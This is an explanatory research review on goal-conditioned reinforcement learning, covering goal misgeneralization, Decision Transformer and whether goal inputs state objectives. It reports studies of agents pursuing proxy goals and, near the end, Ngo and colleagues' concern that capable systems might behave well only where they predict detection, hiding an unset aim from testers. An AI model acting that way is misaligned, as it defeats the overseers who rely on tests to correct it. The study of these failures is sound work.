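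Researchers disagree about how much stitching depends on temporal-difference learning, in which an agent learns from its own later predictions. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) argues that methods without it can stitch too. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which uses only futures within recordings, also reached 56% in Lawson and colleagues' mazes with image input, but it averaged 4% in the point mazes.

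These results are compatible with the success of imitation in Yang and colleagues' point task. Moving straight towards the goal works from anywhere on an open surface, but it isn't enough in a maze, where the right first step may lead away from the goal.

### New instructions

An instruction can pair a familiar verb with an object that never appeared with it in training. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, a September 2026 preprint, trained two VLAs by reinforcement learning on 45 tasks from the simulated benchmark MetaWorld and tested them on five others. π0 succeeded in 69.9% of trials and π0.5 in 59.3%, up about 20 and 18 percentage points from before this training. This shows considerable skill with new tasks, but only a swap test within the new scenes would show whether the policies were following the new instructions.

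Some studies, including *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded what the robot went for. When it failed, it often went for a familiar goal, such as the place where the named object had stood in training.

### Telling the two failures apart

When goals are positions, recording where an agent ends up can distinguish failures that have the same return. Suppose three agents were trained on goals between 0 and 10 metres along a track. A user starts each one at 5 and sends it to −6. The first stops at 0, the nearest familiar goal. The second gets as far as −4, and the third goes to 6 because it ignores the minus sign. If the reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, and each episode lasts 50 steps, all three have a return of −50.

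A single end position can still be ambiguous, because the agent at 0 may have been heading for −6 when it got stuck. A swap test between two new goals is more informative. If the agent also stops at 0 when the goal is −3, changing the goal did not change where it stopped. If it stops at −2 for a goal of −3 and at −4 for a goal of −6, its end position moved by two-thirds of the change in the goal. The input then still has substantial control, and the agent mostly lacks accuracy or skill.

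Yang and colleagues' plots of the point task provide this kind of evidence for position goals, at least for the paths, but the averages from their robot tasks, the quadrant experiment and OGBench do not.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026 preprint) shows how to collect such data for objects, though its agents had no goal input. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, some with a colour or shape it had never encountered. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

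Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. An agent facing something new may therefore have consistent preferences of its own. To adapt the test to goal-conditioned agents, one could name one of the two objects as the goal and record whether the agent reaches that object, the other or neither.

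### Goals that cannot be reached

Some new goals are impossible, such as a position inside a wall or an object that isn't in the room. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) produces an action for every g and can't reject a goal unless its designers add a way to do so. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) defines a target as τ-feasible if the policy has some chance of reaching it from the current state within τ steps. Feasibility therefore depends on the agent's skill as well as the environment.

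In principle, an agent could use its value function to detect an impossible goal. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019) uses a function V(s, g, t) that is zero if the policy will reach g after t steps and nonzero otherwise. But a learned value function can be wrong about unfamiliar goals too. Hindsight relabelling makes this worse, because every relabelled goal is one that the agent reached. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* notes that some planning methods ignore feasibility, while others often estimate it incorrectly and may still favour infeasible targets.

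The doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) found that most planning agents "blindly trust" the intermediate targets they generate. Training a separate evaluator to reject infeasible targets improved several kinds of planning agent. An agent can replace an infeasible target it generated itself, but it should stop or report back if a user's goal is impossible.

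An agent can obey its goal input even when the goal is impossible. If it is given an unreachable position and stops at the wall nearest to that position, it has followed the input as far as it could. But if a robot is asked for a bottle and fetches a bowl because there is no bottle, it has substituted another goal. The VLAs in earlier tests often did something like this when the instruction named an absent object.

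Language-model agents that use software tools can also keep working on tasks they can no longer complete. In a May 2026 preprint, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues took tasks that agents had solved and removed the tools that all the successful approaches had relied on. Across nine models, the rate of wrongly continuing with such a task reached 73.9%. Systems of several cooperating agents made this mistake much less often.

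An agent may also continue with a task it recognises is impossible. *Agentic Self-Awareness*, an October 2026 preprint, therefore proposes measuring both how likely the agent thinks it is that the task is feasible and whether it commits or defers, once the decisive evidence is available. If the agent knows the task is impossible and commits anyway, better feasibility estimates alone will not make it stop.

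## What decides behaviour when the goal input leaves something open?

A reachable goal can still be incomplete. "Fetch the bowl" doesn't specify which of two bowls the robot should fetch, and a target position doesn't specify the route. The agent acts anyway, so something else must determine what it does. Some of the clearest evidence comes from agents with no goal input, which could learn what to pursue only from their training rewards.

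### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

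"Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish the two goals, however much the obstacles varied. When Langosco and colleagues separated the goals by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. When the wall was made permeable, the agent kept going right and passed through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The training algorithm also learns a value estimate, which it uses to improve the policy. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to it. So the policy and the value estimate had learned different substitutes for the coin.

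The substitute, or proxy, doesn't have to match the intended goal perfectly. In a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and the agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys more easily because it came across them more often than it got a reward.

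### Defining goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. To make "pursuit" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: it was trying to reach some goal from a list of possible goals, or it was following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. If the reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation, they count the failure as goal misgeneralization.

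Langosco and colleagues tried this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the negative log-likelihood (lower means more probable) was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second. For paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route, it was 72 and 69, so the test correctly classed these as a failure of capability. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to know in advance which goals to list.

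Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a looser definition that applies outside reinforcement learning too. It has three conditions in the new setting:

- The model is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would be enough to make it do the task well.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, in the sense that an observer can describe it as doing another task well.

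The definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything. It therefore covers a robot arm that fetches the scene's usual object instead of the one in the instruction, as long as the arm could easily learn to fetch the right one. The capability condition is the main addition to the earlier definition. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it is the weak point because "a little further training" has no sharp limit.

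One of their examples shows why it matters to distinguish this failure from incompetence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could find the order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters substituted a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and accumulated negative rewards, even though its observations included the rewards and doing nothing would have scored about zero.

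### Which cue does the agent follow?

Langosco and colleagues also tested which of two equally predictive cues an agent would follow. They trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seems to prefer colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to test whether they preferred colour to shape. They found that shrinking the image for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and most agents still preferred the gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line.

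Their explanation is that the agents receive an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green grid. In the red grid, a yellow gem stands out and a green line doesn't. In the green grid, both stand out, and an agent using it may well go for the line. The first agent would seem to prefer colour and the second shape, but they may differ only in which grid they use. In agents trained on plain black backgrounds, their choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

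These agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Many agents with opposite preferences were equally good at getting through the maze. In another batch of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. So testing one agent may not help much in predicting how another trained by the same procedure will behave.

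Brown and Young, whose agents had consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier result, though the objects and images were different. The preference also depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all the features.

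Their model of these preferences gives a rough way to calculate which cue an agent will follow. Let φ be the list of features of the training object and φ′ that of a new object. If the agent starts with no preferences, the value of the new object as a share of the training object's is

share = (φ′ · Kφ) / (φ · Kφ)

K is a table of numbers fitted to the agents' choices. Its diagonal gives the strength of each feature (8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond, 1.6 for black) and its other entries describe how much training on one feature affects another. Putting in the published values gives:

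| Trained on | New object with the same shape | New object with the same colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 63% | Red ring: 25% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 42% | Red ring: 47% |

Red is a weaker cue than a cross but a slightly stronger one than a diamond. In 79% to 88% of clear-cut pairs, the full model correctly identified the object that an agent chose more often. The figure depends on whether the comparison accounted for episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

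Earlier training also affects behaviour. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second task. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger, and the agent learned much less about the new feature. Someone who knows only the last stage of training may therefore predict the wrong preference. However, each agent had a single random seed, and given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, averages over many agents are more trustworthy than any single case.

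### A second, unintended goal input

In a workshop paper, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) combined the two situations in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals. Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment determined which goal the agents pursued, and so worked like a goal input that nobody had designed. They call this implicit goal conditioning.

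Dorn and colleagues present their proposal only as an attempt at an explanation, and describe the agents' choices as "often inexplicable". An informal post on the forum LessWrong, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, describes a more concrete case. Some channels in a maze agent's network pointed towards the cheese when it lay in a 5-by-5 area at the top right, and often towards the corner when it lay elsewhere. In this case, the position of the cheese seems to affect which one the agent pursues.

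One way to look for this would be to reverse the swap test by keeping the goal input the same and changing one feature of the scene, as Li and colleagues did when they moved the robot's arm. If the agent then goes to something else that fits the input equally well, that feature helps select the agent's goal, as the goal input does.

### "Red" when shape also matters

Suppose a robot's goal input is the word "red" or "blue", and every training scene contains a red bowl and a blue bottle. The robot gets a reward for fetching the object of the right colour. The designer means the word to refer to colour, but the robot would earn the same reward if it took "red" to mean "bowl" and "blue" to mean "bottle". A swap test in these scenes wouldn't show which meaning the robot had learned, because it would switch to the correct object either way.

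Now put a red bottle and a blue bowl on the table.

| Input | Robot that uses colour | Robot that uses shape |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | Fetches the red bottle | Fetches the blue bowl |
| "blue" | Fetches the blue bowl | Fetches the red bottle |

The second robot had full control by the measure used earlier (the change in the probability of pursuing the right object), but here it scores −1. Its goal input has as much influence as before, but the connection between the word and the colour failed because training never separated colour from shape.

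A different problem arises if the table holds four objects, a bowl and a bottle in each of two colours. Choosing one of the four takes 2 bits of information, and the colour word supplies at most 1. Even a robot that understands "red" perfectly must use something else to choose between the red bowl and the red bottle. It may always take the bowl because red things in training were bowls, which would be a learned preference. Or it may take whichever is nearer, in which case the layout of the table acts as a second input. Either choice obeys the instruction, since both objects are red, but the person who typed "red" might want the bottle and has no way to ask for it.

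Training ties a goal input only to the distinctions that varied along with it and affected the reward. Everything else depends on the network's biases, its earlier training and chance. An agent can still get the rest right. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, whose values the model had to ask for. Gopher then dealt correctly with expressions that had one or three unknowns, although it had seen no examples of either. But when there were no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it knew the value of every variable. Apparently the examples, which all included a question, outweighed this instruction.

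### Training on the levels that tell goals apart

An obvious remedy is to train on scenes where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. These scenes are hard to find because designers often don't know what the proxy is. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose letting an algorithm search for them. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose substantial reward.

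Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average, and α is at most ε, this agent is an acceptable result of training.

The alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible return in level θ and what the policy π gets there:

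G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax regret training minimises the agent's largest regret on any level. If 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.01, but its regret in one of those levels can be close to 1. An adversary that chooses the training levels with the highest regret would therefore keep choosing those levels until the agent went for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the agent can observe the whole level, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

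This was tested in three small grid games. In one the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of the keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until the share of levels that distinguished it from the intended goal reached about 10% in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every version of regret-based training worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer.

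The practical methods fell short of the theorem because most versions could fill their store of high-regret levels only with levels from the original mix or variations on them. The adversary seldom found distinguishing levels when they were extremely rare, and had nothing to select when there were none. A version that could edit ordinary levels into distinguishing ones could prevent the failure even when the original mix had none.

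The other failure came from how the algorithm estimated regret. It usually doesn't know the best possible return in a level, so it used the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. In the distinguishing levels of the keys game, chests were scarce and the agent rarely did well by chance, so the algorithm underestimated its regret. In that game, the more flexible of the two adversaries did worse than ordinary training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the same adversary the true maximum return, it prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried.

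The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. For the robot with the one-word input, an adversary could find that a red bottle beside a blue bowl causes trouble. But it can't determine which of two red objects "red" should refer to, and until the designer specifies that in the reward, fetching either one has zero regret.

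## Does the input state an objective or select a learned behaviour?

Suppose a robot always brings the bottle when asked for the bottle and the bowl when asked for the bowl. It passes every swap test, so its goal input fully controls which object it brings. The robot may still have only two stored routines and use the word to pick one, which would make the goal input a behaviour selector. Or the word may specify the outcome, and the robot finds movements that achieve it in the current scene. The goal input is then an objective specification, which is what most people assume when they type an instruction.

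### What each reading predicts

One can write a selector as

π(a | s, g) = β_k(g)(a | s)

where β₁, β₂ and so on are the routines from training and k(g) is the number of the routine that goal g calls up. An agent with an objective chooses by consequences instead:

a = the action that maximises P(g comes about | s, do(a))

The selector's formula has no term for the routine's effect in the current scene. The two agents therefore behave alike only when the routine leads to the outcome.

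| Change | Selector | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| The bottle stands in a new place | Reaches for the old place | Reaches for the bottle |
| A box blocks the usual path | Pushes against the box or stalls | Goes round it |
| The goal is new | Does a familiar task or something arbitrary | Attempts the new task, perhaps badly |
| The cabinet door used to open when pulled but now slides | Keeps pulling | Tries something else |

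None of these tests is conclusive by itself. A routine that includes some feedback, such as "move the gripper towards anything bottle-shaped", would follow a moved bottle without an objective. An agent with an objective may also fail. It will pull the sliding door at first because it cannot know that the door has changed, so only its behaviour after a failed pull is evidence, and only if it is able to slide a door.

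Judging by the first test, the input seems to select a learned behaviour in many of the robots described so far, since they closed their grippers where the named object used to be.

### A colour word that means "down"

The April 2026 preprint *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a case in which the instruction strongly influenced behaviour but selected a movement. In a simulated coffee-making task, a red object and a blue object stood one above the other. Some instructions named a position ("top" or "bottom") and others a colour. In training, the red object was at the bottom whenever the instruction said "red". The experimenters then gave the same instructions with the colours swapped. The models had trained with all the objects and positions, so the movements were familiar. The table shows how often each model grasped the correct object.

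| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Picking an object at random would succeed 50% of the time. GR00T N1.6 succeeded only 5% of the time, so it was not ignoring the colour words. According to the preprint, "red" triggered a learned downward movement whatever the camera showed.

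The same kind of rule could also explain the 100% score on position words. "Bottom" calls for a downward movement in every layout, so a robot that ties each word to a movement will always get the position words right. The score therefore doesn't show that GR00T N1.6 looked for the object at the bottom. If the experimenters had tested only the training layouts, the colour words would probably have looked just as reliable.

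The other two models failed differently. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object, which happened to be correct for "top" and "red". π0.5 often stalled. The preprint hypothesizes that the word pulled its movement down while the image pulled it up, so the two cancelled out.

A goal input can also select a whole learned sequence. In another task from the preprint, robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink, and they succeeded in 40% to 75% of trials with these orders. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded in only 0% to 15% of trials and tended to start with the burger. They had practised packing each item but had never started with the fries, so lack of practice may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain why they reached for a burger that wasn't in the instruction.

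Stopping at the right time does not establish that an agent has an objective, because a learned response to a cue could also produce it. A real arm running π0.5 held still when the lemon was already in the basket, as it would if its objective were to have the lemon there. But when there was no lemon and no other object to grasp, it closed its gripper on air. The preprint attributes the correct stops to a simple cue, an occupied basket.

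### Agents that receive a score as their goal

The distinction is clearest in agents conditioned on a target return, because the goal is a number that one can compare with the result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained such an agent with the type of network used for language models. They took recorded episodes and calculated the return-to-go at each step, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

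R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

The network reads the sequence R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂ and so on, and learns to predict each recorded action. At test time the user supplies R̂₁, and a program subtracts each reward the agent earns. If the user asks for 500 and the agent has collected 120, the network receives 380.

Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and found that it was highly correlated with the return the agent achieved on every task. The requested and achieved returns matched almost perfectly in Pong and with two of the simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In the game Seaquest, the user could request a higher return than the best recorded episode had earned, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the agent can sometimes extrapolate.

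Another comparison in the paper suggests that the requested score selects a learned behaviour, although the previous result looks like an agent pursuing the score it was given. Chen and colleagues trained plain imitators on only the best-scoring 10% of the recorded data. Across a set of simulated robot tasks, these imitators averaged 56.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while Decision Transformer, trained on all the data and asked for a high score, averaged 56.1. With plenty of data, asking for a high score therefore worked about as well as training on only the best recordings. With much smaller Atari datasets, Decision Transformer usually did far better than the imitators (267.5 against 28.5 in Breakout), apparently because it could also learn from the episodes left out of their training.

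Selecting a learned behaviour can be enough to solve a task that nobody demonstrated on purpose. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and open a door in a third. Agents that moved at random succeeded 3.1% of the time. Decision Transformer, trained on 10,000 random episodes and given a request for success, succeeded in 94.6% of trials. An imitator trained only on the successful episodes reached 95.1%. The actions that the successful random walks had in common were enough to solve the task.

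### Why the request and the result come apart

Later studies found a much looser match. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, gave agents seven evenly spaced targets within the range of the recorded returns and rescaled the results so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest 100. Across twelve datasets of simulated robots, Decision Transformer missed its target by an average of 19.5 points. With a four-legged robot, it kept collecting reward at a nearly constant rate after reaching its target, so the return-to-go fell far below zero without changing the agent's behaviour.

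They attribute the error to the architecture. In the first layer, the token that predicts the action attended mostly to earlier states and very little to the return-to-go. Their version processes the returns separately and combines them with the states and actions in a way the network cannot easily bypass. This reduced the average error to 10.8 points. The improvement is better evidence for their explanation than the attention weights, because it comes from changing the network and measuring the agent's behaviour.

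But the architecture was not the only cause. For HalfCheetah, the dataset made a large difference:

| HalfCheetah recordings | Decision Transformer's error | Error with the new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| From an agent at many stages of learning | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| From one moderately skilled policy | 36.9 | 36.3 |

If one policy made all the recordings, high and low returns follow much the same actions and differ largely by chance. The return then carries little information about the action, so training is unlikely to connect them. Changing the network to make better use of the return can't supply behaviours that the recordings lack. Varied recordings may also explain why the plots from 2021 looked so good, since those for the simulated robots used recordings from many stages of learning.

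Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested a wider range of requests, up to the highest returns in the benchmark. They found that HalfCheetah agents hardly responded to the number at all. Their remedy trains a second network, Q(s, a), to estimate the return that will follow an action. Training then penalises the policy if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimate. In symbols, it aims for

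∂Q(s, π(s, R)) / ∂R ≥ 0

The root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores, averaged over nine datasets, was 21.39 points on the expert scale for Decision Transformer, 18.58 for the architecture of Tanaka and colleagues, and 9.01 for the new method.

Again, a high score does not reliably indicate control. QT, an earlier method, also uses value estimates but pushes the policy towards high-value actions regardless of the target. Its best scores on the nine datasets totalled 808.6, against 685.4 for Decision Transformer, but its average gap was 34.22.

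Yang and Zhang also tested their agent on a task it had not trained on, running at a given speed, by converting each speed into a target return. The agent averaged −142.3 (higher is better), compared with −764.6 for Decision Transformer and between −273.6 and −38.6 for methods trained specifically for the task. The target return evidently worked as a speed control, which is some evidence that its meaning carries over to a new use. But an agent that only selects from a smooth range of learned gaits would do the same, because running faster does not require a new way of moving.

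### Copying what came before a score

An accurate match between request and result would still leave open what the number does. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, answer this by working out what such a policy learns from unlimited data. Let β(a | s) be the probability that whoever made the recordings took action a in state s. By Bayes' rule, the trained policy is

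π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The policy reweights each action in the recorded behaviour by how often the return R followed it, so it copies what people or programs did in the episodes that ended with R.

Take a choice between a gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and a safe option that always pays 5. Suppose half the recordings show each choice. Only the gamble ever pays 10, so

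π(gamble | 10) = 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

| Requested return | What the agent does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always gambles | 1 |
| 5 | Always takes the safe option | 5 |
| 0 | Always gambles | 1 |

An agent asked for a return of 10 does the same thing as one asked for 0. Raising the request from 5 to 10 therefore cuts the average return from 5 to 1. Adding more recordings doesn't help, and neither does changing the mixture, because the result is the same even if only one recording in a thousand shows the gamble.

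An agent with the objective "end up with 10" would also gamble. If a person needs 10 to buy a ticket, the safe option is useless and the gamble is their only chance. The example therefore shows that a target return is a bad way to ask for high earnings, but it doesn't prove that the agent is a selector.

One of the counterexamples from Brandfonbrener and colleagues does separate the two. In similar terms, suppose there are two gambles. The good one pays 10 with probability 0.9, but only 10% of the recordings show it. The bad one pays 10 with probability 0.1, and the other 90% show that. Then

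π(good gamble | 10) = 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The agent takes the good gamble half the time and gets 10 in 50% of episodes. An agent that pursued the outcome would always take the good gamble and get 10 in 90% of episodes. The copied policy does worse because its choice depends on how often each action was taken in the data it copied, as well as on how often that action yields 10.

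Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a similar problem. One action always pays 1, and two gambles lose money on average. Of the recorded episodes that paid exactly 1, two-thirds took the sure action, and a third took a gamble that returns −2.5 on average. A policy that copies these episodes averages

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. In the experiment, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 even with the best choice of target, while a method that learns the value of each action got the full 1.0. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Decision Transformer won 57% of games, and increasing the data twentyfold, to five million frames, made no difference.

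Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reach a goal consistently only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no further information about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who knows the return also knows that the gamble paid off. *Causality of GCRL* describes the same problem as selection bias. Return depends on both the action and luck, so selecting episodes by their return creates an association between the two that doesn't exist when the agent acts.

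For worlds with little chance in them, Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a guarantee. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1,

requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here ε is the largest probability that a step turns out differently from its usual result, α is the share of recordings that achieved the requested return from the same start, and H is the number of steps. The guarantee also requires the requested return to fall by each reward the agent receives, as it does in Decision Transformer. If every step is deterministic, ε is zero and the agent achieves at least the requested return on average, provided that some recordings did. But even with ε = 0.001, ten steps and α = 0.1, the agent could fall short by up to 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one recording in a hundred reached the requested return, the limit on the shortfall rises to 10.2, which guarantees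 nothing because it exceeds the maximum return.

Decision Transformer's original tests used simulated robots and Atari games, which are nearly deterministic. Selecting a past behaviour and pursuing an outcome look most alike in such environments, so the tests couldn't reveal this problem.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups the episodes so that an episode's group does not depend on its luck, then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the example above, it would ideally label every gamble 1 and every safe choice 5. A request for 5 would then produce 5, and no recording would be labelled 10. In the game 2048, ESPER raised the win rate from 57% to 81%. The agent still chooses among behaviours from the recordings, but the labels now give those behaviours' average returns.

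The argument also applies to goals other than scores. *RvS* (2021) treats target states and target scores as two cases of one method, in which a policy learns to predict the action from the current state and a later outcome. A robot trained this way to put a bottle on a tray copies the episodes in which the bottle ended up there, including any in which it slid there by luck. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for agents that receive several target scores at once.

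### Is the difference only one of degree?

A defender of these agents can reply that a goal input that selects among enough learned routines is as good as one that states an objective. An agent with a routine for every place the bottle might stand and every box that might block the way will find the bottle in every such scene. Any policy is a fixed mapping from states and goals to actions, and no finite set of tests can show whether it looks up an action or works one out.

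If someone opens a window, a thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep the room warm by running the boiler for longer. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat goes on sending the same signal to no effect. Calling it simply a selector or an agent with an objective would hide which disturbances it can overcome. The distinction between selecting a behaviour and having an objective has no practical importance for someone who only ever uses an agent under conditions that the tests covered.

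It does matter beyond those conditions, where the number of routines becomes a problem. A building with 20 doors, each open or shut, has 2²⁰ possible layouts, or just over a million. An agent that stores routes must have learned one for every layout, whereas an agent that works out routes needs a map and one method of searching it. If learning favours short rules, as the compression account of simplicity bias suggests, enough variety in training should push a network towards working out routes. With little variety, storing a few routes is the shorter solution.

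An experimenter can therefore measure the degree to which the input states an objective rather than selecting a learned behaviour. The experimenter lists changes that leave the goal within reach, such as shut doors or moved objects, trains the agent on some of them and tests it on the others. The measure is the share of new changes after which the agent still pursues the goal by a means that could work. A control group of agents trained on the test changes would show how hard those changes are. The result would apply only to the kind of change on the list, so an agent that gets round every shut door may still press the wrong button when someone rewires a lift.

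### What planning would add

Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that learns separate models of the current state, the effects of actions and the reward each state brings. At each step, PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts and scores their outcomes, and refines the best sequences.

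PlaNet has no goal input, but one could replace its reward model with a score for how well a predicted outcome matches g. The goal would then affect only the scoring, and predictions of what leads to what would stay the same for every goal. Such an agent could handle all the changes in the first table, provided that its predictions were good enough. A blocked path would show up as a predicted failure. A new goal would need no new routine, only a new score for outcomes that the agent can already predict. In the gamble, if the agent scored outcomes by how much they pay and averaged over its predictions, it would find that the gamble is worth 1 and the safe option 5. (A planner that considered only the luckiest prediction would make the same mistake as Decision Transformer.)

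Planning isn't always necessary, since moving straight towards the goal is enough on an open floor. Prediction starts to help at the first wall.

Planning does not guarantee obedience either. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the part of the agent that scores outcomes is biased, better predictions can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, if the score for "red" actually measured height, a planner would find effective ways to fetch the wrong cup.

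### When editing the input edits the objective

If a goal input specifies an agent's objective, a person can change that objective by editing a line of text. This requires at least three conditions to hold.

The input must control the agent's behaviour in every state that matters, including in the middle of a task. In one kitchen, π0.5 followed every change of instruction made at the start of an episode, but hardly any that named a new object once the arm was well under way. Someone who tested changes only at the start would have concluded that the robot was correctable, and would have discovered the problem only when trying to stop a mistake.

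The input's meaning must also carry over to new situations. Changing "blue" to "red" altered what GR00T N1.6 did, but the arm moved down instead of to the red object. A person reading the instruction would have predicted the wrong result, so being able to read and edit the goal gave little oversight. The meaning must also hold when luck changes or when the usual way of achieving the goal changes. In those cases, an agent conditioned on a return can keep copying a behaviour that no longer earns that return.

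The remaining condition is that the agent has no other learned aim that the input just switches on or off. Suppose the key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained also had an input with two settings, "open the chests" and "wait". It collects keys and opens chests on the way when set to "open the chests", and stands still when set to "wait". The agent's aim is to collect keys under either setting, so a person can use the input to start or stop the key collecting but not to give the agent a different aim. This is hard to notice when keys are scarce, as in training, because the input then seems to have full control and the right meaning.

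An experimenter can look for an aim that the goal input doesn't set by offering the agent the same side benefit under many different goals. If the agent makes a detour for keys whether it is supposed to open a chest, reach a door or fetch a lamp, something other than the goal input is setting part of its objective. The test can only find aims that the experimenter thinks to give the agent a chance to pursue. Ngo and colleagues suggest that much more capable systems might learn to behave as intended except where they predict that nobody will detect the difference. Passing the test would then be weaker evidence that the agent has no such aim, because its behaviour could depend on whether it was being tested.

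## Do language-model agents keep to the goal in their prompt?

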